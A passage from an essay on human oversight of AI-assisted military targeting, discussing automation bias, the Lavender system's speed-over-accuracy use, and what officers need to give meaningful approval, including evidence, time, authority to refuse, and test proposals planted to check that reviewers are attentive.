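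Software that can only warn against attacking a target is safer than software that proposes targets. If the warning software wrongly flags a barracks as a school, the army loses some time or perhaps a lawful target. Automation bias would then make officers more cautious, since those who defer to a false alarm hold their fire. But they may also take the absence of an alarm as proof that a building is safe to attack. Showing officers what the program has not checked, for instance "no image since 2019", could reduce this danger.

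Faster software could also leave more time for difficult decisions. Suppose ten analysts each work 12 hours a day and take four hours to prepare a target, so they prepare 30 a day between them. If software cuts the work to 20 minutes per target, they can prepare the same 30 in 10 hours and have 110 hours left for further checks, more than three and a half hours per target. But if a commander wants as many targets as possible, the same analysts can prepare 360 and have no time left for those checks. RUSI's analysis concludes that Israel's use of the technology in Gaza was more about speed than accuracy, and the first day of the war in Iran fits the same pattern.

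In another defence of Lavender, B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is close to Arkin's argument that machines lack anger. But he also said that the machine did the work coldly, and that this made it easier. The software may have kept grief out of the choice of names, but the officers who set the casualty limits were grieving too, and several described a mood of revenge.

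### What real approval would require

An officer's approval can protect civilians only if the officer can discover that something is wrong and stop the strike. The time available for this depends on the target. A crew defending a ship has seconds, but the school in Minab had been visible from space for years, and somebody could have checked it long before the war. For fixed targets, armies can do most of the checking in advance and use the final minutes to check what has changed. If time runs out, the default should be not to attack, unless waiting would put lives at risk.

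The officer also needs the evidence behind the proposal, not only a score. For a person, that might mean the intercepted messages, the date of the last confirmed sighting and any reason to think the phone has changed hands. For a building, it would include recent images and notes from analysts who disagreed. To judge proportionality, the officer must also know what the strike is meant to achieve and how uncertain the casualty estimate is. No one can examine everything in a large operation, and Woodcock points out that legal judgement in targeting is spread across a whole command. Someone still has to weigh the advantage and the harm together, because otherwise each office may assume that another has done so.

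Officers need the authority to refuse a proposed target in practice as well as on paper. B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. An officer in that position may have the right to reject a proposal and still expect to suffer for it. Commanders could help by not judging performance by the number of targets approved, and by letting a refusal stand unless a more senior officer overrules it in writing.

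Outsiders could use records of refusals to check the reviewers' work. If software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are mistakes, a good reviewer might catch 60 of them and wrongly reject 5 per cent of the other 900, making 105 refusals. The approved targets would then include 40 mistakes among 895, or about 4.5 per cent instead of 10. If the records show only three refusals, the reviewer caught at most three of the 100 mistakes.

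A low number of rejections could also mean that the software was very good, so an army would need another way to tell whether officers were checking its proposals. Airports test their baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures. An army could plant false proposals in training or in a review queue, with safeguards against anyone acting on them, and see how many officers reject a building labelled as a command post that has a playground outside. It could test proportionality judgements this way only with clear cases, such as a proposed strike on an apartment block full of families to kill a single rifleman on the roof, because experts disagree about less clear ones.
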